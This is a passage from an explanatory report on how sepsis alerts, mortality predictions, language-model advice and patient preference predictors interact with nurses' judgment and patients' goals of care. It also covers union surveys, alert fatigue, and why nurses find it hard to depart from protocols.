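Records are even scarcer in outpatient clinics, where there is more time to talk. *Low rates of structured advance care planning documentation in electronic health records* examined 187,316 outpatient encounters at Stanford with patients aged 65 and over. Only 4.2% had advance care planning information in a standard location, and about 40% of those entries were scanned documents.

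A record can also be out of date. *Early detection of critical illness outside the intensive care unit* (2016), a report from two Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California, describes an 89-year-old man with advanced dementia who came in with a broken hip and a do-not-resuscitate order. Staff changed the order to full code for surgery, and nobody changed it back. By the time his breathing worsened, the physician in charge had changed three times. The latest one expected to put him on a breathing machine and assumed that a colleague had discussed the full code order with the family. A deterioration alert led a social worker to check his records and find the earlier order. His son then told the hospital's supportive care team that the family just wanted him to be comfortable.

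Any program that read this man's code status field would have classified him as wanting resuscitation. Such mismatches seem to be common. Comer, Hickman and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment Provided*, interviewed the surrogates of 363 older hospital patients who could not decide for themselves. 128 surrogates thought care should focus on comfort, but 41 of their patients (32%) were full code.

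Comer and colleagues found that 46.6% of all patients received at least one treatment that conflicted with the surrogate's goal. This probably overstates the problem, because they counted full code status as a conflicting treatment. More than half of the conflicts involved full-code patients whose surrogates wanted something between comfort care and full treatment. Someone may want to avoid burdensome care and still accept one attempt at resuscitation. Under a narrower definition, which for comfort-focused patients counted only intensive care, ventilation, surgery and resuscitation, the share fell to 17%.

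Errors in recorded code status tend to favor more treatment. In *More than one in three proxies do not know*, a study in a Maryland intensive care unit, 35 of 122 proxies named a preference that conflicted with the patient's code status, and 32 of those 35 said the patient would want less life support. The proxies could also be wrong, but the usual default of full code would produce this pattern.

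### Rules that silence an alert

An exclusion rule stops an alert for certain patients. Northern Light Health has one for patients with palliative care orders. Boussina and colleagues describe another for COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, which prevented alerts once comfort care measures had started.

A trial of pop-up sepsis alerts for nurses and prescribers has a similar limit. According to Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients*, the trial has 12,284 patients and excludes anyone with an active order for "comfort measures only." Not all alerts have such a rule. UCLA Health's *ED Nurses—Sepsis BPA* (2017), an instruction sheet for emergency nurses, lists the conditions that stop its alert, such as a sepsis bundle already under way, but comfort care is not among them. The hospital may have changed the alert since then.

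Insulin software may depend entirely on a person to turn it off. Dubois and colleagues describe stopping for palliative care as a rule of the LOGIC-2 trial, not a function of the program, and they do not list goals of care among the program's inputs. Such a program would keep prompting for glucose tests on a dying patient until someone ended the protocol.

The comfort care exclusion in Medicare's SEP-1 measure affects the hospital's score, which staff calculate after treatment, but does not silence alerts. Epic's data tables for SEP-1 record whether a clinician ordered hospice or palliative care before severe sepsis or within six hours afterward. An alert rule could use the same orders, but only those placed before the alert fires. If the woman's alert fires at four and the prescriber orders comfort care at six, the hospital can leave her out of its score, but her nurse has already had to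 deal with the alert.

Exclusion rules can also silence an alert that would have helped. If comfort care orders had turned off the alert for the woman, who still wanted antibiotics by mouth, her nurse might have taken longer to recognize the new infection. Keeping the alert but changing its message could be better, for example to "Possible sepsis in a patient receiving comfort-focused care. Check for pain and fever, and ask the prescriber which treatments she accepts." Hospitals would need to test this, since it would bring back some interruptions that exclusion rules were meant to remove.

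A rule that recognizes only comfort care also fails patients who want some treatments and not others. It would classify the man with the chest infection, who agreed to 48 hours of treatment without a breathing tube, as wanting every treatment. More detailed orders help only if staff record them consistently. *Partial Codes Risk Whole Confusion* (2026) examined 15 partial code orders, which allow some resuscitation measures and exclude others, for 12 children and young adults. Only about half of the orders had a matching note that covered every part of the patient's preferences. Two patients also had a portable order form that called for full treatment.

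### Override menus

If an alert fires anyway, its menu limits what the nurse can record in response. COMPOSER's menu had three options (no infection, treatment under way, will notify a physician), and none was about the patient's goals.

Suppose the man with the chest infection looks septic but tells his nurse he wants no more drips. The nurse could not truthfully choose "no infection suspected". "Will notify a physician immediately" would be accurate and would bring in the right person, but it would not record why the nurse had not started treatment. The nurse can explain this in a note, but someone counting responses to the alert would probably not see it. The alert can return after 8 hours if the nurse chooses "no infection suspected" and after 12 hours for the other two responses, so a nurse on the next shift could get the same alert and have to ask him the same questions.

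The lack of a goals option can also mislead the people who maintain the software. Suppose nurses reject 50 alerts in a month, 35 because the patient does not have sepsis and 15 because the patient has declined treatment. If the only suitable button is "no infection suspected," the hospital will count 50 false alarms. It might then raise the alert threshold and miss sepsis in people who want treatment. With a separate button for goals, the hospital would see that the model was right about some of those 15 patients and that the record did not show their wishes.

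UCLA Health's alert had a similar gap. Nurses had to choose an answer to dismiss it, and they could answer that they would screen the patient again, that the bundle was in progress, or that they would tell the patient's nurse if someone else was caring for the patient.

Other alerts do include a response option about the patient's wishes. Alberta's redesigned sepsis alert has one for palliative or comfort care, although the alert is for prescribers. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert for high blood pressure in people with kidney disease that let clinicians choose "will discuss with patient." They chose it in 179 of 1,243 alerts (14.4%). So clinicians will use such an option, but this one records only that they plan to talk with the patient, not what the patient decided.

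A box for typing a reason is a poor substitute for software that takes the patient's goals into account. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff typed a reason in fewer than 0.5% of them, and about two-thirds of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC." A short menu would probably work better if it separated "patient declines this treatment" from "treatment limits on file, checking with prescriber." Both choices should still require a call to the prescriber, because a hurried nurse could otherwise use them just to dismiss the alert.

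### Alerts that prompt a conversation

Software can also prompt clinicians to ask patients what they want. It usually does this by estimating the patient's risk of dying. According to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in the field.

The best evidence comes from cancer clinics. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) first reported a trial that gave clinicians predictions of which patients were likely to die and prompted them to talk with those patients about their illness and priorities. Groups of clinicians started receiving the prompts at different times, in random order. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports the later results for 20,506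 patients. Clinicians had these conversations in 13.5% of encounters with high-risk patients, up from 3.4%. The share of patients who received chemotherapy or similar drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

This is good evidence that prompts lead to more conversations, although more than 86% of the high-risk encounters still had none. Many patients would rather avoid late chemotherapy, so the fall in its use is encouraging, but this does not prove that each patient received the care they wanted.

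The evidence from hospital wards is weaker because it comes from a study that matched patients but did not randomly assign them. In *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, physicians at community hospitals who received messages about patients at high risk of dying within 30 days were five times as likely to discuss goals of care before discharge as physicians of similar patients who received no message. They also had these discussions earlier in the stay.

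Kaiser's program gave nurses a larger role. Every six hours, its software estimated each patient's chance of needing intensive care within the next 12 hours. If the estimate was 8% or higher, a rapid response nurse responded and could start medical treatment, a process for clarifying the patient's goals, or both. In the smaller hospital, a social worker then checked the chart for problems such as a missing surrogate. Only the hospital physician could change the code status, after talking with the patient or surrogate.

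One such check concerned a 78-year-old man with heart failure whose chart listed his sister as surrogate. He had named his brother during an earlier stay because he did not trust his sister to make good decisions for him. The next day he told the supportive care team that he wanted to change from full code to do not resuscitate.

The Kaiser team compared patients whose alerts fired at the two hospitals with similar patients at 19 other hospitals that did not yet use the system. For those 19 hospitals, the researchers worked out afterward when alerts would have fired.

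| | Two hospitals with the program (147 patients) | 19 other hospitals (146 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate clearly recorded before the alert | 31.3% | 14.4% |
| Surrogate clearly recorded after the alert | 57.8% | 19.4% |
| Goals-of-care discussion within 24 hours | 38.8% | 21.9% |
| Palliative care consultation within 24 hours | 46.3% | 24.0% |

The two hospitals had a head start because they had begun a wider effort to record patients' wishes earlier than most of the others. But the share of patients with a recorded surrogate rose by 26.5 percentage points at these hospitals after the alert, and by only 5 points at the others, so the program probably contributed to the increase. The results for goals-of-care discussions were less consistent, with discussions taking place for 50.0% of patients at one of the two hospitals but 27.4% at the other, which was not clearly better than the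 comparison group.

Other hospitals have included a discussion of goals of care among the possible responses to an alert. In a workflow from a Society of Teachers of Family Medicine (STFM) conference handout, two nurses first examine the patient and check whether the deterioration alert is valid. The patient's nurse then talks with the medical team about what to do, and the options include a goals-of-care discussion and a family meeting. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* describes an emergency department program that notifies the nurse when a very urgent patient has an advance care planning document on file. The program separately prompts the prescriber to start a conversation about goals.

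Yale New Haven Health may have a similar step in its pathway for eCART, the machine-learning score that researchers have compared with nurses' impressions. *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), from AgileMD, the company behind eCART, reports that Yale's pathway for prescribers includes a goals-of-care assessment. Yale's nurses have a different pathway, in which they take vital signs more often and record whether they are worried. The evidence for the goals-of-care assessment comes from the company. Yale New Haven Health's *New tool will help clinical staff intervene earlier* (2024) mentions pathways for nurses and physicians but not goals of care. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Yale New Haven Health uses eCART to support clinicians and patients*, which quotes the health system's chief quality officer, doesn't mention goals of care either.

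AgileMD reports that nurses complete the sepsis screen, the worry assessment or both for over 90% of patients with raised scores, but gives no such figure for the goals assessment. There is better evidence that eCART predicts deterioration well. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that eCART outperformed five other scores in 362,926 patient encounters, though its first author, Dana Edelson, co-founded AgileMD. Yale reports a 13% relative fall in mortality since it adopted eCART. Neither result shows whether patients received the treatment they wanted.

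Staff should not mistake a high risk of death for a wish to avoid treatment. Russell and colleagues interviewed 32 people with end-stage disease, directly or through a surrogate, and 12 of them chose full resuscitation or were unsure. After a prompt, staff should therefore ask an open question about what matters to the patient, rather than request a signature on a do-not-resuscitate order.

Language models might eventually hold part of this conversation. Northeastern University (2026) reports that its researchers found potential for them to conduct serious illness conversations. This finding falls far short of showing that a model would serve a frightened patient on a ward well.

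### Treatment advice that responds to stated values

A language model that recommends treatment could take the patient's own words into account, which a sepsis score cannot. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* tested this with 50 scenarios about simulated patients. Three experts rated the recommendations 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. The model did best when it received the values as a short, plainly worded story about the patient. This suggests a nurse's brief note about what a patient has said could be more useful to such a model than a row of checkboxes.

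Hospitals should test whether a stated preference changes the advice. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) does this with a simple method in four language models. Each model is given the same case repeatedly, with only one sentence changed. In that sentence the patient says, for instance, that quality of life matters more than length of life. Other versions concern risk, cost or the burden of treatment, and one states no preference. Each response includes a rating of how aggressive the recommendation is, from 1 to 5, and a statement of whether the patient's values influenced it. If a model's responses state that the values had an influence but give the same recommendation for opposite preferences, a nurse should not rely on that statement.

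### Predicting what a patient would want

None of this helps when a patient cannot speak and has left no instructions. Some researchers propose using software to predict what the patient would choose. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. They proposed surveying many people about their background, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what people similar to the patient tend to choose. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for individuals, a language model trained on material the patient has produced, such as messages and other writing.

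The usual alternative is a human surrogate. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the 68% accuracy from the pooled analysis of 16 studies is based on 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 patients and their surrogates. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life, so the figure is a poor guide to smaller decisions, such as whether a patient would accept another blood test.

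*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. This is too harsh, since surrogates are right 68% of the time, while coin tosses would be right only half the time on yes-or-no questions. But beating 68% could be easier than it looks. Suppose 75% of people would refuse a breathing machine in a particular kind of coma. A program that always predicted refusal would be right 75% of the time, but wrong about every person who wanted the machine. Researchers should therefore report a predictor's accuracy for people with unusual preferences as well as its overall accuracy.

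Talking in advance does not reliably make surrogates more accurate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that, in the pooled analysis, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were not significantly better at predicting them. Nor were surrogates chosen by the patient significantly better than those assigned by law. But agreement varied widely across studies, from 33% to 100% with a median of 71%, according to *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024). In one of these studies, of 50 pairs, accuracy was 29% higher among those who had talked beforehand. Such conversations may also help by leading the patient to write something down.

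There is little evidence yet that AI would do better. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) reports that language models can predict average patient choices with about 70% accuracy, but that it is unclear whether they can predict an individual's choices. Its own test of GPT-4 uses 605 artificial patients, whose decisions about accepting a kidney transplant came from a statistical model of real patients' answers. Even a good result would mainly show that GPT-4 can recover patterns in that model. Wendler himself told Kusterbeck, a health care journalist, that nobody yet knew whether a preference predictor would work, because "no one has built one and tested it out."

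Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized predictor is unnecessary if the patient left evidence of her wishes. If she once wrote to a friend that she never wanted to live on a ventilator, her family and physicians can read the message themselves, in context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the predictor is unhelpful because it can only produce a plausible answer based on what other people want. This second point is hard to rebut. The first is less convincing in an emergency, when nobody has time to search through ten years of messages, but that is a reason to build a tool that finds her statement and shows it to her family rather than one that predicts her wishes.

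Another objection is that people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in ways that were hard to predict. It argues that human surrogates have the same difficulty. That is fair, but a daughter who spoke to her mother yesterday may know about a change that is missing from old data.

Some ethicists also object that respecting people's autonomy means letting them choose, which even a correct guess about their wishes doesn't do. The same objection applies to a surrogate's guess, but patients can at least choose their surrogate. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest using predictions as one of several considerations in judging what is in a patient's best interests.

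In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using software to predict what a patient would choose. They wanted to decide how much weight to give the prediction, and worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care or that it might be biased against minority groups. The other five would not use it because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

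Wendler suggests that a clinician could tell the surrogate the tool's prediction and plan to follow it unless the surrogate has reason to think the patient would want something else. This could relieve a daughter of the feeling that she alone is deciding whether her mother lives. But the Ohio State experiment suggests that people find it hard to set aside a prediction once they have seen it, even when other evidence contradicts it. It would be safer to show the daughter a prediction only after asking what her mother has said. If the tool predicts that a septic patient would refuse treatment, the nurse should call the surrogate and the prescriber at once, and should not withhold antibiotics because of the prediction alone.

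## What makes it hard for a nurse to depart from a protocol?

A nurse with a good reason to depart from a protocol may still follow it, because departing usually takes a phone call, time and a willingness to take the blame. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who found the BioButton's alerts vague, described such a case to the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2023.

### Melissa Beebe's patient

The software at UC Davis Medical Center flagged one of Beebe's patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong, because the patient had leukemia and she thought the algorithm had not taken that into account. An abnormal white cell count is weaker evidence of infection in someone with leukemia. In the same article, Penn Today's *When AI overrules the nurses caring for you*, Kenrick Cato of the University of Pennsylvania's nursing school said that there are "lots of things an algorithm can't see in a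 clinical setting".

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, a summary of the *Journal* article, reports that Beebe understood that nurses had to follow the protocol once the software flagged a patient, and that she needed a physician's approval to override it. She said she could face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative for sepsis.

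"I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts. She called the feeling moral distress, the strain of knowing the right action and being kept from taking it.

UC Davis described the rules differently, telling the *Journal* that it recommends steps such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert but does not require them. It said a nurse who feels strongly that a step makes no sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. The hospital also said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless the override is "blatantly against standards of care."

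In both accounts the nurse calls a physician, but they differ on whether she needs the physician's permission and on what happens to her if she is wrong. A nurse acts on the rules as she understands them, so a hospital that considers a protocol optional should say so in the protocol itself, where a nurse on a night shift will see it.

The negative test does not prove that Beebe should have refused, and no single blood test rules sepsis out. Leukemia and its treatment weaken the immune system, and sepsis can kill such patients quickly, so a blood test may be worth doing even when sepsis is unlikely. Her case is better evidence of the pressure she felt than of harm from the protocol. The same pressure would be more dangerous if the protocol's next step were to give two liters of fluid.

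### The union's surveys

Beebe represents nurses for the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States. When the national union surveyed 1,042 registered nurses about conflicts like hers, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% (about 7% of everyone surveyed) could not override it.

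A larger survey ran from January 18 to March 4, 2024, and drew responses from more than 2,300 registered nurses who belonged to National Nurses United. In its press release, the union gives a separate base of respondents for each main result.

| What nurses said | Which nurses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Their assessment does not match the computed acuity | Those whose employers use acuity algorithms | 69% |
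| They cannot change the score | Those in facilities that score a patient's likely outcome, risk of a complication or progress toward discharge | 40% |
| They cannot change the software's assessment | Those in facilities where devices capture images or sound, for instance to score pain or wounds | 29% |
| The automated handoff report does not match their assessment | Those whose employers use automated handoffs | 48% |

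Hospitals use acuity, a measure of how ill or fragile a patient is, to predict how many hours of nursing care the patient will need. The 69% figure therefore concerns staffing more than treatment, and it does not measure how often sepsis alerts are wrong.

Later accounts often omit that the 69% applies to only some of the survey's respondents. National Nurses United's *Risky Business*, an article in the union's magazine, reports the mismatch for "about two-thirds of nurses". The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the surveyed nurses had disagreed with a computer's prediction at some point. Only half of the respondents said their employer used such a system, so the 69% amounts to about 35% of everyone who answered.

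The 40% is also easy to misread, because a nurse who cannot edit a risk score may still be free to depart from the protocol attached to it. There is even a case for locking the score, since manual corrections would make the model's mistakes harder for its maintainers to find. The nurse needs a place beside the score to record a disagreement, and a way to act on it.

The union has a stake in these results. When it published them, it called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care and argued that patients need more nurses instead. Mills Rodrigo reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that the union also wants a federal law limiting how many patients each nurse can have. Members who were angry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey is good evidence that many nurses have these complaints, but its percentages may not hold for American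 nurses in general.

Distrust also appears outside the union's own surveys. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, a 2026 survey by the website Nurse.org, found that only 22% of nurses trusted AI tools to support safe care, while 39% were unsure. Only 19% believed nurses had a real say in choosing the tools.

Kaiser Permanente, a large health system based in California, disputes the union's account. A spokesperson said its technologies help nurses work more effectively and improve patients' outcomes, according to *Nurses push back on healthcare tech* in Becker's Hospital Review. Kaiser also told Scientific American that its care teams still make the decisions and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its systems. But Robert Pearl, who once ran Kaiser's medical group in Northern California, told KQED that he agreed with the nurses' concerns.

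### Too few nurses, too little time

Lack of time can make it hard for nurses to override a protocol, even in a hospital that never punishes overrides. Suppose the man with the chest infection has a standing order for 1,800 mL of fluid. Hanging the first bag takes his nurse a few minutes. Questioning the order means examining him, looking up last year's creatinine, phoning the prescriber, waiting for a reply and writing a note, while other patients ring their bells. Raising a concern about his goals of care can take longer still, because the nurse may have to wake him, give him time to answer, and then find a prescriber who will come and talk with him.

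Acuity software can make this shortage worse. Kaiser's record system calculates staffing levels from what nurses chart about their patients, according to National Nurses United's *Humanity is the heart of nursing*. The union says acuity scores leave out many of the educational and emotional needs of patients and families. In the union's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024*, Deb Quinto Capistrano, a Kaiser nurse in San Francisco, says she teaches patients throughout their stay but gets credit for it only once they have an active discharge. If the software treats conversations about goals of care the same way, the time nurses spend on them will not bring the unit more staff.

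Late charting worsens understaffing. A nurse with too many patients falls behind on the chart, so the software underestimates how ill the patients are and the unit gets fewer nurses than it needs. Cathy Kennedy, a Kaiser nurse and union president, calls this "a vicious cycle". The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence in the union's release is testimony, not staffing records.

Scheduling software affects which colleagues a nurse can ask for help. HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, developed a scheduling tool called Timpani with Palantir and uses it at roughly 130 of its 190 locations. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarizes a *Wired* investigation, reports nurses' complaints that Timpani schedules too few people or too few experienced ones. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a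 union leader, recalled shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior and she had to delay care for the sickest patients while she guided her colleagues through milder cases. HCA says nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions.

An inexperienced team is likely to rely more on protocols because its nurses have nobody nearby to ask when a rule may not fit. Jeff Breslin, who has trained nurses for years at a Michigan trauma center, told the *Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

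Timpani is also one of three tools that Wells and Park examine closely in their report for the AI Now Institute. According to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news item on the report, nurses said Timpani had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave, and once left an intensive care shift badly short of staff. The report opens with a nurse working a night shift she had asked not to work, because all week she could not find anyone able to override the scheduling system. She uses at least eight kinds of AI during the shift.

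Wells and Park argue that AI tools should be judged on more than technical benchmarks because they also change what nurses do and who holds power over them. They found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. This is a useful correction to studies that measure only accuracy. However, their evidence comes from focus groups, a workshop, and industry and news sources, which can reveal a problem but not how common it is. Neither they nor the HCA nurses show that short-staffed nurses follow more bad suggestions than well-staffed ones. Testing that would require matching staffing records to override records.

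### Time targets and monitoring

The most direct account of managers marking nurses down for disagreeing with software comes from Kaiser's call centers, where nurses advise patients by phone. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers routinely criticize nurses for calls longer than 15 minutes or summon them to evaluation meetings. Nurses work from a script and are told to give no more than two or three pieces of advice. Pa Vue, a nurse and union representative, said she had seen colleagues get lower scores for going against the software's recommendations based on their professional opinion. Her own score fell after she repeated advice to a patient with unusual symptoms who she feared might have a heart problem.

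Another nurse described a call from an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse first feared the woman was suicidal, then realized she was in shock and needed someone to talk to. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back, fearing a lower score and a reprimand. The call could also have been the first chance for someone to hear what the woman wanted from her remaining time.

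Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance. It says its call-center tools support quality assurance and that people review and oversee them. The nurses spoke while their union was preparing to negotiate a new contract, and several were union representatives. Nobody has shown that the time pressure harmed patients. A public records request in 2024 turned up no patient complaints to the state regulator about Kaiser's call times, although a caller would seldom know that a nurse had left something out.

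Monitoring may be widespread in hospitals too. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals described behavioral tracking. Tracking can influence a nurse even without a penalty. Because Medicare scores the sepsis bundle all or nothing, a manager has much more reason to ask about fluid that a nurse did not give than about fluid that a nurse should have questioned. Clinicians told the *Journal* that nurses who suffer for overriding an algorithm will come to rely on it more.

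### Alert fatigue

Alerts can also wear nurses down until they dismiss good ones. Nurses have complained of systems that flagged a bowel movement as an emergency, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal. Beebe said everyone on her unit knew the sepsis warnings were unhelpful. She said they were often wrong, and that she had sent patients to intensive care for whom the alert never fired.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate every one. He told the National Nurses United magazine that he could spend nearly an hour following up on false alerts. For each, he had to call the attending physician, and both of them had to write a report. He said he finds the sickest patients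 by asking their nurses whether they have concerns.

If Mitchell's estimate is right, his alerts are more accurate than those from Epic's second sepsis model, most of which were false. The burden also depends on how much work each alert creates. Spending two minutes at the bedside on a false alert is worthwhile if it helps catch sepsis early, but a false alert that takes a physician's time and two reports can keep a nurse from a patient who is clearly getting worse.

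Time pressure can lead a nurse to follow an alert blindly or dismiss it carelessly, depending on which is quicker. Starting the treatment is easiest when the alert comes with a standing order and a manager checks for missed steps, but if the alert is a pop-up with a close button, it is easiest to close it. A rushed nurse may do both in one shift, and either way no one examines the patient or asks what he wants.

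Better software could ease the strain. A nurse quoted by the University of California said that every emergency room patient could once be subject to the full, labor-intensive sepsis protocol. The nurse said an AI model now helps staff rule out patients who are not at serious risk, so that they can concentrate on the rest. If a tool works this way, nurses have fewer protocols to question.

### A survey of 239 Romanian nurses

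*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) examines how fatigue, moral distress and team climate relate to overriding alerts. It draws on a survey of 239 registered nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, from January to March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing software that scored patients' risk of getting worse, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for the chart. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on any of it.

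The nurses read eight short scenarios and rated how likely they would be to override, dismiss or modify the AI's recommendation in each. Total scores could range from 8 to 40. In one scenario, the software rates a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse would dismiss the alert and carry on with the existing plan.

Alert fatigue was the strongest correlate of nurses' intention to override. After adjustment for other factors, nurses who scored 5 points higher on the 12-to-60 fatigue scale scored about 1.6 points higher on the override scale. Override scores averaged 9.4 in the low-fatigue group and 18.9 in the high-fatigue group. The high-fatigue average was still below the override scale's midpoint of 24, so nurses in that group also rated an override as unlikely on average.

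The link between alert fatigue and overriding alerts is probably weaker than the reported figures, because the two scales overlap. The fatigue scale includes a statement about dismissing alerts without fully reading them, so a nurse who agrees with it will also score higher on a scale that asks about dismissing alerts.

Clej and colleagues also sorted the nurses into three profiles:

- resistant nurses (32.2%), who had the most alert fatigue, moral distress, mental load and sleep trouble, and the strongest intention to override;
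- nurses with balanced trust (41.0%), who fell in between;
- over-trusting nurses (26.8%), who had the lightest burden and the weakest intention to override.

The data don't fully support these names. The researchers grouped the nurses by working conditions and well-being, and named the groups only afterward, by comparing their answers about trust. Nobody checked whether the software's recommendations were correct, so a well-rested nurse who accepts most of them may be right to trust them.

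Moral distress accounted for about a third of the statistical link between fatigue and the intention to override. Perhaps constant alerts make nurses feel that the software is pushing them to act against their judgment, and they resist it. Or nurses who already feel overruled may find each alert more irritating. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. Beebe's case complicates the first explanation because her moral distress came from complying. A nurse may say on a questionnaire that she would override an alert but still draw the blood when a manager is waiting.

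Psychological safety is the shared belief that people on a team can raise concerns, question decisions and admit doubt without suffering for it. In teams where nurses reported more of it, the link from fatigue to overriding through moral distress was weaker (0.041, compared with 0.142 in teams with little of it). Nurses who felt safer also had a weaker intention to override. This doesn't necessarily mean they were less willing to object, because the override scale doesn't distinguish a careful refusal from a careless click. A nurse who can easily raise a doubt with colleagues also has less need to dismiss an alert alone. Clej and colleagues suspect that in teams with less psychological safety, overriding becomes a reflex or something nurses hide.

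Together, the measured factors explained 34% of the variation in intention. The researchers had no records of what nurses did when real alerts fired. They warn against using such a questionnaire to label individual nurses as likely to override, because that would add surveillance and blame to the pressures the survey describes.

### What helps nurses speak up

The evidence that nurses feel unable to object is much stronger than the evidence on how to change that. Clej and colleagues suggest removing unnecessary alerts, holding discussions after ethically difficult cases, and teaching teams set routines for raising concerns. These ideas follow reasonably from their survey, but the researchers did not test any of them.

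Older research supports paying attention to leaders. In 2006 Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson published a survey of staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units. Physicians generally felt safer speaking up than nurses did, but the gap was smaller where leaders invited and valued other people's opinions. This too is an association and doesn't show that the leaders narrowed the gap, since units with good working relationships may also produce such leaders.

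Many hospitals teach set phrases for objecting. TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork program from the US government, teaches staff to escalate from "I am concerned" to "I am uncomfortable" to "This is a safety issue." The phrases are easy to remember under stress, but training alone may not get people to use them. In a randomized experiment published in 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues gave practicing anesthesiologists a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took the workshop first did not speak up more than those who took it afterward. Nurses have less authority than physicians, so they may well need more than a workshop too.

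There is stronger evidence for a different approach, which is to pass on a nurse's worry without requiring the nurse to argue for it. The randomized trial of CONCERN, the score based on nurses' charting, found a lower death rate when the score was used. Nurses at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston hesitated to use it at first, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and hospital leaders assured them that it was meant to support their judgment. Patricia Dykes, one of the trial's leaders, says such tools can increase nurses' autonomy. But CONCERN only signals that a patient may be getting worse. Nurses can't use it to object that a fluid is wrong for a dialysis patient, as Adam Hart did in an argument with his charge nurse, or to report that a patient has declined the fluid.

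Nurses could also raise objections before a hospital starts using a tool. Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, interviews the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, who is enthusiastic about sepsis models that spot gradual changes but worries that tools designed without nurses will add to their work. He would include a working triage nurse and a specialist in nursing software in any redesign of emergency triage. An opinion piece in American Nurse recommends testing rough prototypes on real wards and watching what happens when an alert goes off during medication rounds. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts bedsores and now trains her colleagues to use it. The hospital's digital chief told Scientific American that her enthusiasm is partly why so many staff have adopted it. High adoption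 is encouraging, but it does not show that nurses find it easier to disagree with the tool.

A simpler change would be to make it easier to depart from the protocol. A hospital could specify in its sepsis protocol whom to call at three in the morning, which steps can wait for the answer and for how long, and that a good-faith call will not count against anyone. This would directly address Beebe's uncertainty about the rules. The hospital could test the new wording by introducing it on some wards before others and counting calls, delayed antibiotics and unwanted treatment.

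Phrases written for safety concerns also work poorly when the nurse's reason is the patient's goals. A drip that a patient does not want may be safe, and a prescriber who hears "this is a safety issue" may reply that it isn't one. The nurse caring for the man with the chest infection would do better to report his words and ask for something specific: "He told me at six that he doesn't want any more drips. Can you come and talk to him before I start this?"

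## Who answers for the decision in law and professional ethics?

If the man with the chest infection dies after his nurse withheld the fluid, or struggles to breathe after the nurse gave it, his family may sue and the state board of nursing may investigate. Several parties can be held responsible for the same decision: the nurse for what happened at the bedside, the prescriber for the order, the hospital for its staff and protocol, and possibly the developer for the software. In the United States, most of the rules that would apply predate the software.

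### Duties that predate AI

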